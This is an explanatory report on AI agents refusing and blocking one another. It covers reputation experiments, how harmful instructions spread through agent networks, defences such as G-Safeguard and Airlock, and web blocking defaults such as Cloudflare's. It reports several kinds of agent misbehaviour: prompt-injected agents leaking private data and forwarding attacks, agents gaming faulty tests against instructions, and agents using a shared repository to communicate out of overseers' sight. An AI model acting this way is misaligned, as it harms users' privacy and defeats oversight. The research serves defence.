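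Zhu and colleagues ran eight models five times each. Without gossip, all four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, refused to help anyone. With gossip, they helped 69% to 100% of the time. The four simpler chat models helped 0% to 36% of the time without gossip and 60% to 99% with it. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to cooperate even with gossip. Nobody can punish a donor after the last round, so donors have no incentive to help in that round or, by the same logic, in any earlier one. The reasoning models were responding to incentives, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use refusal as an incentive.

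Agents in ALIGN also coped with some lying. When two agents always defected, praised each other and invented complaints about the rest, most models still earned more than the two liars, because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

Withholding a donation is close to refusing to deal, because the partner can do nothing to the donor. The difference is that an observer who sees only that one agent gave another nothing can't tell whether it was punishing a cheat or being selfish. This may explain why cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0 and did not tell agents which was good. Even when they explained the code, several models cooperated less than with full messages. The same problem may also partly explain why records did so little in CoopEval, where agents saw past moves without anyone's comment on them. For refusals between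 real agents, this is an argument for attaching a reason that others can read.

### Language models that can refuse

Agents had a real power to refuse in RepuNet, a system described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). It had 20 agents with names and personalities. In the prisoner's dilemma, which used the payoffs from the worked example, ten agents were self-interested and ten were altruistic. All of them ran on GPT-4o mini and began without any connections. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, and could pass on gossip to a third agent. It then decided whether to keep or cut its link to that partner.

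The agents also played two other games. In one, they chose whether to join a scheme for saving electricity. In the other, a trustee promised to share the returns on an investment and then decided whether to keep the promise. Ren and colleagues ran each game five times and measured how many agents cooperated in the last five rounds, then repeated this with parts of the system removed.

| Version of the system | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
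|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Honest agents formed tight groups and cut off the cheats, much as people did in the networks that Rand, Arbesman and Christakis studied. The prisoner's dilemma results were similar with two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

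Ren and colleagues did not test whether the power to cut links made these agents cooperate. Agents in the versions without reputations also had a network of links, but cooperation still collapsed. The versions differed in whether agents kept assessments of each other to guide their choices. RepuNet also had each agent assess its own reputation in writing, which may have prompted it to behave well whether or not others would cut it off. A test of refusal would keep the reputations and remove the ability to cut links.

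*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) offers a hint of what refusal does without reputation. Six agents played the prisoner's dilemma in a tournament, and either player could end a match after any round and move on to the next opponent. Agents had too few rounds to finish every match, so they had a reason to save rounds for good partners. In any one tournament, all six agents ran on the same small model. Tonini and Galke ran each tournament five times with each of three models.

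When agents played only for themselves, two of the models cooperated 21% and 22% of the time, and the third 50%. When the agents were also split into two rival teams, the two less cooperative models rose to 43% and 32%, mostly because agents cooperated with their own teammates. Tonini and Galke let agents leave in every version, so their results don't show how much lower cooperation would have been without that option. But the freedom to leave did not produce high cooperation by itself, probably because leaving hardly hurt the agent left behind, which moved on to an opponent with no record of how it had treated others.

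These models were small, and Tonini and Galke expect that stronger ones may behave differently. Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest this, since the reasoning models responded most sharply when their behaviour began to affect their future. But none of these tests compares the same agents, given the same information, with and without the power to refuse, so none isolates the effect of refusal.

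### Voting to remove an agent

In another experiment, described in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9, 12 or 25 language models played a game in which every agent had to vote each round to remove somebody. An agent was removed if about two thirds of the group voted against it. The whole group won if it shrank to a set size within a time limit, which was 20 rounds for the smaller groups. Agents gained nothing by cheating and none had done anything wrong, so the game can't show whether the threat of exclusion makes agents behave. It does show how agents choose whom to exclude when they have no good reason to pick anyone.

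The agents ran on models from up to five developers. When they could not see which model the others ran on, groups of nine won every time and groups of twelve won 83% of the time. When Del Giudice and colleagues labelled each agent with its model family, the winning rate fell to 89% for groups of nine and 50% for groups of twelve. Agents sided with others that had the same label, and the rival camps took longer to agree on a target. Groups of 25 rarely won without labels and never won with them.

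The camps followed the labels even when the labels were false. Del Giudice and colleagues told some agents that they were, for example, Gemma models when they were really Qwen, and the agents sided with the model family they were told they belonged to. Agents also split along label lines when the model names were replaced with colours such as teal and coral. An agent's own writing style had little effect on which camp it joined.

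If agents are to refuse each other on the basis of identity, each needs a lasting label so that others can recognise it if it cheats. But a label that also reveals an agent's maker may lead others to side with or against it regardless of its conduct. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the model's family from the agents while keeping it available to the software that routes and audits their work. A marketplace that let its members' agents vote on exclusions could do the same, and show voters a pseudonym with a record of what the agent had done. Someone would still have to test whether the agents based their votes on that record.

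## Does cutting agents off stop harm from spreading?

The threat of losing partners will not make a hijacked agent behave better, since the attacker controlling it does not bear the loss. Refusing it may still be worthwhile, because it cannot pass harm on to agents that ignore it.

Agents can pass on false claims, habits such as cheating on tests, or instructions planted by an attacker. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent's failure can spread through the whole system, because agents forward and summarise each other's messages and store them in shared memory.

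### How much contact operators must cut

A disease's reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Suppose a wholesaler's agent picks up a harmful instruction and *R* is 3. The instruction spreads to three other agents, from them to nine more, and from those to 27 more.

If operators refuse a share *c* of harmful contacts, each affected agent affects *R*(1 − *c*) others instead of *R*. The spread dies out if *R*(1 − *c*) is below 1, so operators must refuse more than 1 − 1/*R* of harmful contacts to stop it. With *R* = 3, that is more than two thirds.

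Cutting less than this slows the spread without ending it. If operators cut half the contacts, *R* falls to 1.5, and the third step reaches about three agents instead of 27, but each step still reaches more agents than the last. If they cut 70%, *R* is 0.9, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches ten agents on average before it dies out. If they cut 80%, it reaches two or three.

*R* is roughly the number of agents that an affected agent reaches, multiplied by the chance that each of them picks up the harm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, points out that making agents ten times harder to affect does not help if each one reaches ten times as many others. A forum that every agent reads is therefore dangerous. If each reader has a 1% chance of picking up the harm, *R* is about 0.5 on a forum of 50 agents and about 50 on a forum of 5,000.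 Operators of the larger forum would have to cut 98% of the contacts to bring *R* down to 1. Limiting how many agents each post reaches would probably be easier than refusing that many contacts.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that how long an agent stays harmful also matters. If operators catch affected agents in half the time, an *R* of 3 falls to 1.5, and they need to cut only a little over a third of the remaining contacts to bring it below 1.

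Estimates of *R* for language-model agents vary widely. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 30 personal assistants and found that each agent affected early on affected 1.3 to 2.1 others, so operators would need to cut 23% to 52% of contacts to stop the spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) projected an *R* of 21 to 32, which would mean cutting more than 95%. That projection assumed that people clean up only 5% of affected agents in each cycle of contacts. If they cleaned up half, the same model would give an *R* of about 1.6 to 2.4. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats *R* as something to estimate for each deployment, and neither estimate can be assumed to hold for the open internet.

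Agents also differ widely from the average. In the simulated groups of 30, 53% of affected agents affected nobody else, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. Cutting off that 20% would have lowered an *R* of 2.1 to about 0.65. Operators cannot know in advance exactly which agents will spread the most, but the three worst spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their group, so it makes sense to check widely read agents first.

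### One careful operator

In a network of 100 similar operators, a shop that refuses every harmful message protects itself but leaves the other 99 hardly any safer. Its refusals remove about 1% of the harmful contacts, which lowers *R* from 3 to 2.97.

The table shows what happens as more operators refuse, assuming a large network in which agents meet at random and *R* starts at 3. The last column gives the share *z* of the careless operators' agents that the harm eventually reaches if it takes hold, calculated from a standard epidemic equation, *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), using the reduced *R*.

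| Operators that refuse harmful messages | *R* | Careless operators' agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 94% |
| 25% | 2.25 | 85% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 58% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 31% |
| More than two thirds | Below 1 | Almost none |

Careful operators therefore protect careless ones, but mostly once many operators are careful. That protection weakens the incentive to be careful. When 60% of operators refuse, the rest already face a much smaller risk, and some will decide that checking messages isn't worth it. Vaccination has the same problem. An intermediary that filters traffic for thousands of sites could pass the threshold by changing one setting, while separate operators would first have to agree, or at least share their incident reports.

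### Cutting a flagged agent's links

Most laboratory defences work inside a system that one organisation runs, where the defender sees every message and controls every link. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such defence.

1. After each round of conversation, the software records which agent said what to whom.
2. A neural network, trained on earlier records, estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
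3. The software removes the outgoing links of the agents it flags. They can still receive messages, but nobody receives theirs.

Wang and colleagues trained the system on conversations among eight agents and then tested it on larger groups that included attackers. After three rounds, these shares of the agents were behaving maliciously or giving wrong answers:

| Agents in the group | Without G-Safeguard | With G-Safeguard |
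|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 0% |
| 35 | 27% | 3% |
| 50 | 23% | 4% |
| 65 | 51% | 12% |
| 80 | 23% | 2% |

In other tests, G-Safeguard mostly stopped the damage from growing. When attackers gave false answers to common-sense questions in a star-shaped network of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the share of agents that were wrong rose from 25% to 74% without G-Safeguard, but only to 29% with it. But when attackers used malicious tools against agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes that Wang and colleagues tried.

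### Attackers and their victims

Stopping an attacker does not correct the agents it has already persuaded. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared dealing only with the attackers to dealing with those agents as well. When they dealt only with the attackers, the share of misbehaving agents after three rounds was 11% higher in attacks on agents' memories and 30% higher in attacks through tools.

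INFA-Guard sorts agents into attackers, victims and unaffected agents. It replaces each attacker with a copy of an agent that seems harmless. Victims keep their place in the network while a language model removes harmful content from their replies, so they can recover as they hear more from unaffected agents. In attacks through tools on agents running on GPT-4o mini, 67.5% of agents misbehaved after three rounds with no defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. In attacks on the agents' memories, the figures were 38.3%, 18.0% and 6.1%.

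This is evidence against making every refusal permanent. A shopper's agent that read a malicious page on Monday may be harmless by Wednesday, and a block that outlasts the problem only hurts the shopper and the shop. An agent built to attack others should be blocked for much longer.

A shop can't replace a stranger's agent or edit its replies, and may not be able to tell whether the agent has recovered. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* notes that quarantining or resetting an agent can contain it without showing that it has corrected itself. The shop could therefore readmit the agent with low limits at first, the way the coffee-machine repair firm treats unknown sellers.

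### Microsoft's tests on a live network

The experiments above used groups of agents that researchers set up for testing. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting, trading and messaging for weeks.

In one test, a researcher sent a single harmful message to one agent. It reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data and passed the message on. The message then went round the group again and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. No agent stopped it by refusing. It stopped only when the agents ran out of permitted actions, after using more than 100 model calls at their owners' expense.

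Another test shows why blocking the source may not help. The attacker asked one agent to find out about another agent's owner. The first agent rewrote the request as its own friendly questionnaire, and the second agent answered with medical details. The second agent could have blocked the attacker and still answered, because nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the attacker.

Refusals can also spread by mistake. When an attacker got one trusted agent to post a false accusation against another, 42 agents wrote 299 comments, some with invented evidence. A platform that excluded agents based on such complaints would have removed an innocent agent.

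Microsoft Research also saw early signs of resistance. A few agents began warning others about suspicious messages without being told to. One wrote a statement on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. These are anecdotes, with no measured refusal rate, and the researchers regard defences as an open problem. They recommend quarantining suspected outbreaks and limiting how fast agents can post and how many times they can pass a message on.

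A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that warnings work. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one of them an idea to spread, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI. The idea spread much less when that agent could message only one teammate, though this was partly because the researchers had developed the ideas in teams where that agent could message everyone. A short warning in the other agents' instructions made them almost immune to the idea, even with no links cut. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited.

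A warning lowers the chance that contact does harm, so it reduces *R* as refusals do. Operators can warn their own agents without blocking other agents. But an operator that cuts off a large part of the network may also cut off the agents that would have warned it.

### When agents copy a cheat

Most of these harms begin with an attacker, but a bad habit can spread among agents without one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that pass an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, committing to each experiment's design and analysis in advance.

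Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Making the code pass the faulty test anyway counted as cheating. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

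Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one persistent cheater, and showed each agent the latest code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If each of a cheater's six neighbours had a 44% chance of copying it, *R* would be about 2.6, and operators would have to cut more than 62% of the contacts to stop the spread. Both estimates are probably too high, because some agents had several cheating neighbours. *R* also depended on the task. On one problem the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but on another none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

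Rejecting cheating submissions did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the team's record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of those agents cheated too. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

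The reviewer had refused the cheat but left it where other agents could still read it. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, but one of his results suggests that deletion would help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had not. The gap shrank to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes and could no longer see the cheat itself.

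An operator that rejects a bad message should also keep it out of its other agents' memory and shared files. Shared blocklists carry a similar risk, because if an entry quotes the offending code, every agent that reads it could learn to do the same thing. The evidence should go to the people handling the case, and agents should see only the blocked agent's name and the rule it broke.

The timing of a warning matters too. In groups where one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat, but only 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 did after two warnings. These cheats carried no label, but when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

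Refusing cheaters would also leave the original cause of the cheating in place. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that cheating can lead a system to send more work to the agents that cheat. An operator that picks partners by their test scores may therefore choose the agents it ought to refuse.

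Vaid used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But he notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a rule that admits agents based on their model would be unreliable.

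### Late alarms

A refusal works best before anyone has used the harmful output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents running devices in a smart home. A planning agent supplied a schedule with a mistake in it, and an assistant that read it switched a lamp when it shouldn't have. A separate agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. The alarm came either before the assistant had read the schedule or 15 seconds after the assistant began work.

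| Response to the alarm | Wrong lamp commands, early alarm | Wrong lamp commands, late alarm | Unaffected agent's commands, late alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Refuse the planner's output | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's links, as G-Safeguard does | 17 | 11 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Refusing the planner's output solved the problem when the alarm came early, but was no better than doing nothing when it came late, because the mistake was already in the assistant's memory. In seven other workloads, the harm had typically reached 48% of its eventual spread by the time of a late alarm.

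Airlock logs which agent has read what, so it can trace where the bad schedule went and stop only the actions that depend on it. This method requires control of every machine involved. A shop on the open internet has no such log of other firms' agents, and Microsoft Research's questionnaire shows how quickly information becomes impossible to trace.

Cutting agents off also loses useful work, especially when harmless agents are cut off by mistake. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Go Rogue* that groups completed 83% of their tasks under defences that isolate suspected agents, but 97% when the researchers corrected those agents instead. Their method adjusts the model's internal activity, which only whoever runs the model can do. An operator can't correct a stranger's agent this way, so if it refuses the agent, it has to accept the lost work.

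### Harm that needs no contact

The personal assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* never sent each other messages. Their users exchanged ordinary files, such as reports and handover notes, and each assistant read and wrote files only when its own user asked. Harmful instructions still spread from files into the assistants' memory, and from there into other files. In the groups of 30 assistants, the instructions reached 60% to 100% of them, depending on the model. In one group, 22 of the 30 infections traced back to a single file, which was still affecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it.

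Letting agents refuse each other would not have helped here, because they had no conversations to refuse. Resetting an assistant's memory would not have been enough, because the next bad file could affect it again. Operators would have to screen both the files and their agents' memories. In one test, an ordinary classifier caught every infected memory but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

Shared tools raise the same problem inside a single company. Zhan and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used a shared software repository as a message board, and that two days after OpenAI wiped it, new agents had built another.

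### From small networks to the internet

In Microsoft's experiment, a single message passed through six agents. G-Safeguard's largest test had 80 agents, and Vaid's networks had 256. Moltbook, the social network for agents, has more than 1.5 million. Size alone does not raise *R* if each agent still deals with only a few others, but a post on an open forum can reach far more agents than a message could in any of these experiments.

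Agents on the internet also don't take turns, unlike the agents in G-Safeguard's tests. Xu and colleagues compared their detector with ones that, like G-Safeguard, rely on a map of who talks to whom. When agents acted in rounds, the map-based detectors scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 means no missed attackers and no false alarms. When agents acted whenever they had work to do, the score fell to 0.38. Xu and colleagues' detector, which uses each model's internal activity instead, scored 0.94 in the first case and 0.93 in the second.

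The threshold rule assumes that affected agents act independently, but agents that share a supplier or a set of credentials can all fail at once. When agents differ, the harm may die out among those that resist it, whereas agents running on the same model tend to share its weaknesses. If nearly every shopper's agent ran on one company's model, a harmful instruction that worked on one would probably work on the rest.

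## Does blocking by each operator split the ecosystem?

A single block usually does little harm, because the agent's user can do the job by hand or go elsewhere. Critics of blocking worry about what happens when thousands of operators do it, each for its own reasons. They call the result fragmentation, a word they use for three different losses.

An agent may be unable to reach a service at all, as with Muse and Amazon's store, and then it cannot do the task.

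A service may also admit unapproved agents but make them slower to use than approved ones. Suppose the user of an unapproved agent has to confirm each booking by phone, which takes two minutes. Seven bookings would take 14 minutes of her time, and she may decide that the agent isn't worth using. A student who had built her own agent would probably face this delay.

Agents may end up in closed groups, each around one vendor, and deal easily with agents in their own group but hardly at all with others. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that some news sites disallowed the popular AI crawlers except one, which they allowed because of a licensing deal.

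Reducing one of these losses can increase another. For example, signed requests may get honest agents past a block, but they also slow access for agents whose makers don't sign.

### How separate blocks add up

*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of research on agents that work across the web, gives the example of booking a conference trip with several airlines, hotels and transport firms. Suppose the trip needs seven services (two airlines, a hotel, a railway, a taxi firm, an insurer and the conference's registration page), and each independently has a 10% chance of blocking the traveller's agent. The chance that none of them blocks it, so that it can book the whole trip, is 0.9^7, or about 48%.

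If a task needs *n* services and each blocks the agent with probability *b*, the agent finishes the task with probability (1 − *b*)^*n*. To finish nine trips in ten, *b* must be below about 1.5%. A rate that each operator might consider low can stop more than half of the trips. No operator would notice, because each sees only its own blocks.

Ten percent is not far from measured rates. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found that in 2025, 6.5% of websites disallowed ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them, and 6.1% disallowed Anthropic's equivalent. At 6.5%, the agent would finish 62% of the trips. This estimate is rough because those rules were in robots.txt, which an agent can ignore, and some sites block agents without listing them there.

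The 48% also depends on the services deciding separately. If all seven instead apply one list that bars one agent in ten, agents not on the list finish every trip and the others finish none, so agents finish 90% of trips on average. If four services share a list and the other three decide for themselves, there are only four separate decisions, and the figure is 0.9^4, or 66%.

Shared decisions therefore help when a task needs every service but hurt when services can replace each other. The table compares the trip above with one in which any of three companies could handle each step.

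| Share of trips finished | One company can do each step | Any of three companies can do each step |
|---|---|---|
| Every company decides separately | 48% | 99% |
| All companies apply one list | 90% | 90% |

If three hotels decide separately, all three refuse only one agent in a thousand, compared with one in ten if they share a list. The averages also don't show how the losses are distributed. With separate blocks, every agent loses an occasional trip, whereas with a shared list a few agents lose all of theirs.

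Services can also block similar agents without sharing a list, because they all trust the same well-known makers. Suppose each service blocks agents from approved makers 2% of the time and all other agents 18% of the time. If half of the agents are approved, the average block rate is still 10%, but approved agents finish 87% of their trips and the rest finish 25%.

### Cloudflare's defaults

Cloudflare made a shared decision of this sort in 2026. Its *Your site, your rules* announced on 1 July that site owners could control three types of AI traffic separately. Search crawlers index pages to answer questions about them later, and training crawlers collect pages to train models. The agent category includes programs that fetch a page for a chatbot's user and agents that operate a browser.

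Site owners can allow each type of bot, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages that show advertisements. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, software detects which pages show them. The agent setting covers verified agents and unverified bots that behave like them.

The new defaults took effect on 15 September. Cloudflare announced these settings for new websites that day:

| New website | Search | Training | Agents |
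|---|---|---|---|
| Carries advertising | Allowed | Disallowed | Blocked on pages with advertisements |
| All others | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Accounts differ on which existing sites the change affects. Gulf News' *Cloudflare's new rules distinguish search crawlers from AI training and agent bots* includes customers on the free plan who had not chosen settings, as Cloudflare had planned in July. Cloudflare's September announcement mentions only new sites. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* adds sites that had used an older switch called "Block AI Bots" and reports that these sites now also block agents on pages with advertisements. That switch was for training crawlers, so an owner who turned it on in 2025 to protect her articles may now be blocking shoppers' agents without having decided to.

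Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Amazon also argues from ownership, but Cloudflare is an intermediary making the argument for owners who may not have thought about it. Cloudflare is probably right about most of them, since a publisher that depends on advertising earns little when an agent reads the page.

PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* points out that blocking hurts people who use agents to compare products. Review sites can usually replace each other, so a block by one would hardly matter. But many of them carry advertising, and if most keep Cloudflare's default block, an agent blocked by one site will be blocked by the next one too.

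A site can block even an agent that signs its requests with Web Bot Auth and has never caused trouble. Cloudflare used to let verified bots through by default, but it now also requires the site to allow the bot's category. PYMNTS adds that a site can ask a search crawler not to use its pages for training, but it has no similar way to ask agents to limit what they do there, so it can only block them.

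More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare. The share that blocks agents by default must be smaller, because sites without advertising stay open and owners can change the setting. But each new site with advertising adds to that share.

Cloudflare's dealings with the search companies show how much influence it has. Under the July plan, sites that blocked training would also have blocked the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, which collect pages for both search and training. Cloudflare then held talks with the companies, and by September all three had met four conditions or promised to meet them by set dates. One was a public assurance that opting out of training would not lower a site's search rank. Cloudflare labelled the companies "Accountable", and their crawlers kept their access for search.

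Some of the controls already existed, so the threat does not account for all of them. Still, a single publisher probably would not have got those promises. Cloudflare offered no similar conditions under which an agent could access pages with advertisements, though agents' makers may also want to negotiate. Cloudflare concedes that its trust system may extend only to "the users who can afford to be identifiable."

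In November 2025, Amazon's cloud business announced a more open default for its web firewall, which sites use to filter visitors. The firewall would automatically allow agents that prove their identity with Web Bot Auth (AWS, 2025). Its rules for AI traffic had previously blocked unverified bots. The change applies only to customers who use the firewall with CloudFront, Amazon's system for delivering web pages quickly. It lets agents reach more sites, but it favours those whose makers adopt Web Bot Auth.

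### Who pays for a block

If operators lose something by blocking an agent, they have a reason to block less, and the ecosystem is less likely to split. Studies of two older kinds of blocking give conflicting evidence on this.

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied the Fediverse, a social network made up of thousands of independent servers. Users of one server can reply to people on the others. An administrator who objects to what comes from another server can block that whole server, and users of the two servers can then no longer exchange messages.

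The researchers analysed 214 such blocks from 2021 and 2022. They identified active accounts that had replied to someone on the other server before the block, 258 on blocked servers and 150 on the servers that did the blocking. They paired each account with a similar one that no block had affected, then compared the number of posts in the 13 weeks before and after the block.

A typical account on the blocked servers went from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6, a drop of about 21%, while its matched account posted 22.8. Accounts on the blocking servers showed no measurable change compared with their matched accounts. Posts did not become more or less toxic on either side, according to software that rates how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion.

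Colglazier and colleagues detected no harm to the administrators who blocked, but people on the other server were harmed whether or not they had done anything wrong. The blocks didn't improve anyone's behaviour either. The researchers note that users of a blocked server may never learn why it was blocked, which is another reason to attach an explanation to a refusal.

The finding only partly applies to agents. People post less when they lose an audience, but an agent that loses a service fails at every task that needed it. An administrator loses no sales by blocking, while a shop that blocks a customer's agent may lose the order. To isolate the effect of a single block, Colglazier and colleagues excluded accounts that blocks had affected on more than one day, so their study can't show what happens when blocks accumulate, as critics of fragmentation fear.

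*Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) examined Mastodon, the Fediverse's most popular software, and described how a server's failure can disconnect people on other servers. If Ann follows Bob and Bob follows Carol, each on a different server, then Ann and Carol lose their connection when Bob's server fails, unless another path links them. The study also tested the effect of repeatedly removing the best-connected 1% of accounts, and found Mastodon far more sensitive to this than the social network it was compared with. Agents that pass work along have the same weakness. If a hotel blocks a booking agent that serves thousands of travellers, it cuts off all of them, including the ones it would welcome.

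News publishers that blocked AI crawlers seem to have lost visits as a result. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) followed 30 large news sites, including those of CNN and the *New York Times*. Of these, 24 added rules against AI crawlers to their robots.txt files, mostly in the second half of 2023. The study compared the change in each site's weekly visits after it blocked the crawlers with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not yet blocked them or never did.

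Visits fell by about 7% in the first six weeks. To check whether people, and not only bots, were visiting less, Zhao and Berman repeated the analysis with American households' browsing records. They found a similar drop, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. When they assigned random dates to the blocks, no similar drop appeared. They found that 19 of the 24 sites had changed nothing else in the file at the time.

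The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. In a wider group of 500 news sites, it was concentrated in the top 50, and sites ranked below 100 showed no drop. Zhao and Berman think chatbots mention a newspaper less when they cannot read it, so fewer people think of visiting it, but they did not test this explanation directly.

These results concern crawlers that gather pages for later use, and the data end in May 2024, before Google began to put AI summaries in its search results. An agent visits for one person, who is often waiting. A shop that blocks an agent that would have bought something immediately loses a sale, while a publisher that blocks one that only wanted to read loses a visit that earned it little. The 7% therefore doesn't predict how blocking agents would affect either business, but operators probably still lose money when they block visitors that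 would have brought them customers.

Cloudflare reports that fewer than 1% of websites block search crawlers, which send them visitors, while 17% restrict AI training. Zhao and Berman found that under 10% of top retailers blocked AI crawlers, compared with about three quarters of the 30 news sites they studied. So an agent shopping for a pan would probably be blocked less often than one comparing news reports.

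Operators also reverse blocks that do them too much harm. Some of the publishers Zhao and Berman studied removed theirs in 2024. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reported the same for a small number of popular sites, and suggested that licensing deals with AI companies were a likely reason. However, a licence readmits only the company that signed it, so a site that blocks everybody and then makes one deal forms a closed group with that company.

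### Closed and open markets

The economic argument about closed groups starts from how much effort communication takes. *The Agentic Economy*, by Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025), gives the example of someone who would like a new tax adviser but stays with her old one because she would have to explain her finances again. If her agent could explain them to twenty advisers' agents, she could choose the best adviser.

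Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia earn money by bringing buyers and sellers together. If agents could find each other directly, these platforms would lose some of their power. They might still be worth paying to vet sellers and settle disputes, but customers could easily switch between them, so they would earn less.

A large firm therefore has a reason to close its market. It can give people a free agent and restrict which businesses that agent may contact, an arrangement that Rothschild and colleagues call an agentic walled garden. They say the firm can then keep out fraudulent agents, make good ones easier to find, and insure users against an agent's mistakes. But a few dominant firms could take much of the profit and hold back competitors, and a person might need separate agents for work and home that cannot coordinate.

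The alternative is an open web of agents, in which any agent can deal with any other, much as a browser can open any website. Rothschild and colleagues expect this to produce more competition and more new products. An open web would also be harder to build, because companies and governments would have to agree on standards, and agents would need a way to find honest counterparties.

This argument about incentives has no formal model or data behind it, and the researchers don't predict which arrangement will win. One of their examples already looks like a walled garden. In March 2025 Meta gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free AI agents to deal with customers, but only people on Meta's platforms could reach the agents.

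If four vendors each have a quarter of all agents, and agents can deal only with others from the same vendor, two agents picked at random can deal with each other 25% of the time. If one vendor has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the figure is 0.7^2 + 3 × 0.1^2, or 52%. If one vendor has every agent, it is 100%. By this measure a monopoly is the least fragmented market, so an ecosystem where all agents can reach each other isn't necessarily a good one.

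Businesses can reduce the split by joining several groups, as sellers do when they list goods on more than one marketplace. If every shop joined two of the four equal groups, each shopper's agent could reach half of the shops. Joining a second group takes more effort for a small shop than for a large one.

Closed groups seem less likely in trade between firms. *SYLVA* (2026), which proposes an open market for agents, argues that a single closed app cannot easily take over dealings such as those between a hospital and an insurer, because privacy rules and conflicting interests prevent them from merging their data. The coffee-machine repair firm and its suppliers also have conflicting interests, since each would rather hide its prices and budget from the other.

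Rothschild and colleagues also foresaw the conflict behind Cloudflare's default, warning that agents that browse like people could antagonise businesses that depend on advertising. They expect small payments to become more common, since an agent can handle a charge of a few cents that a person wouldn't bother with. If publishers could earn enough that way, they would have less reason to block agents.

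### The case for separation

Some people would argue that an ecosystem where every agent can reach every other is dangerous, and that some separation makes it safer, partly because failures stop at the boundary. Suppose a harmful instruction enters a network of 1,000 agents and spreads from each affected agent to three others. By the equation used for epidemics, it eventually reaches about 940 of them. If the same agents are in ten groups of 100 with no contact between groups, it reaches about 94.

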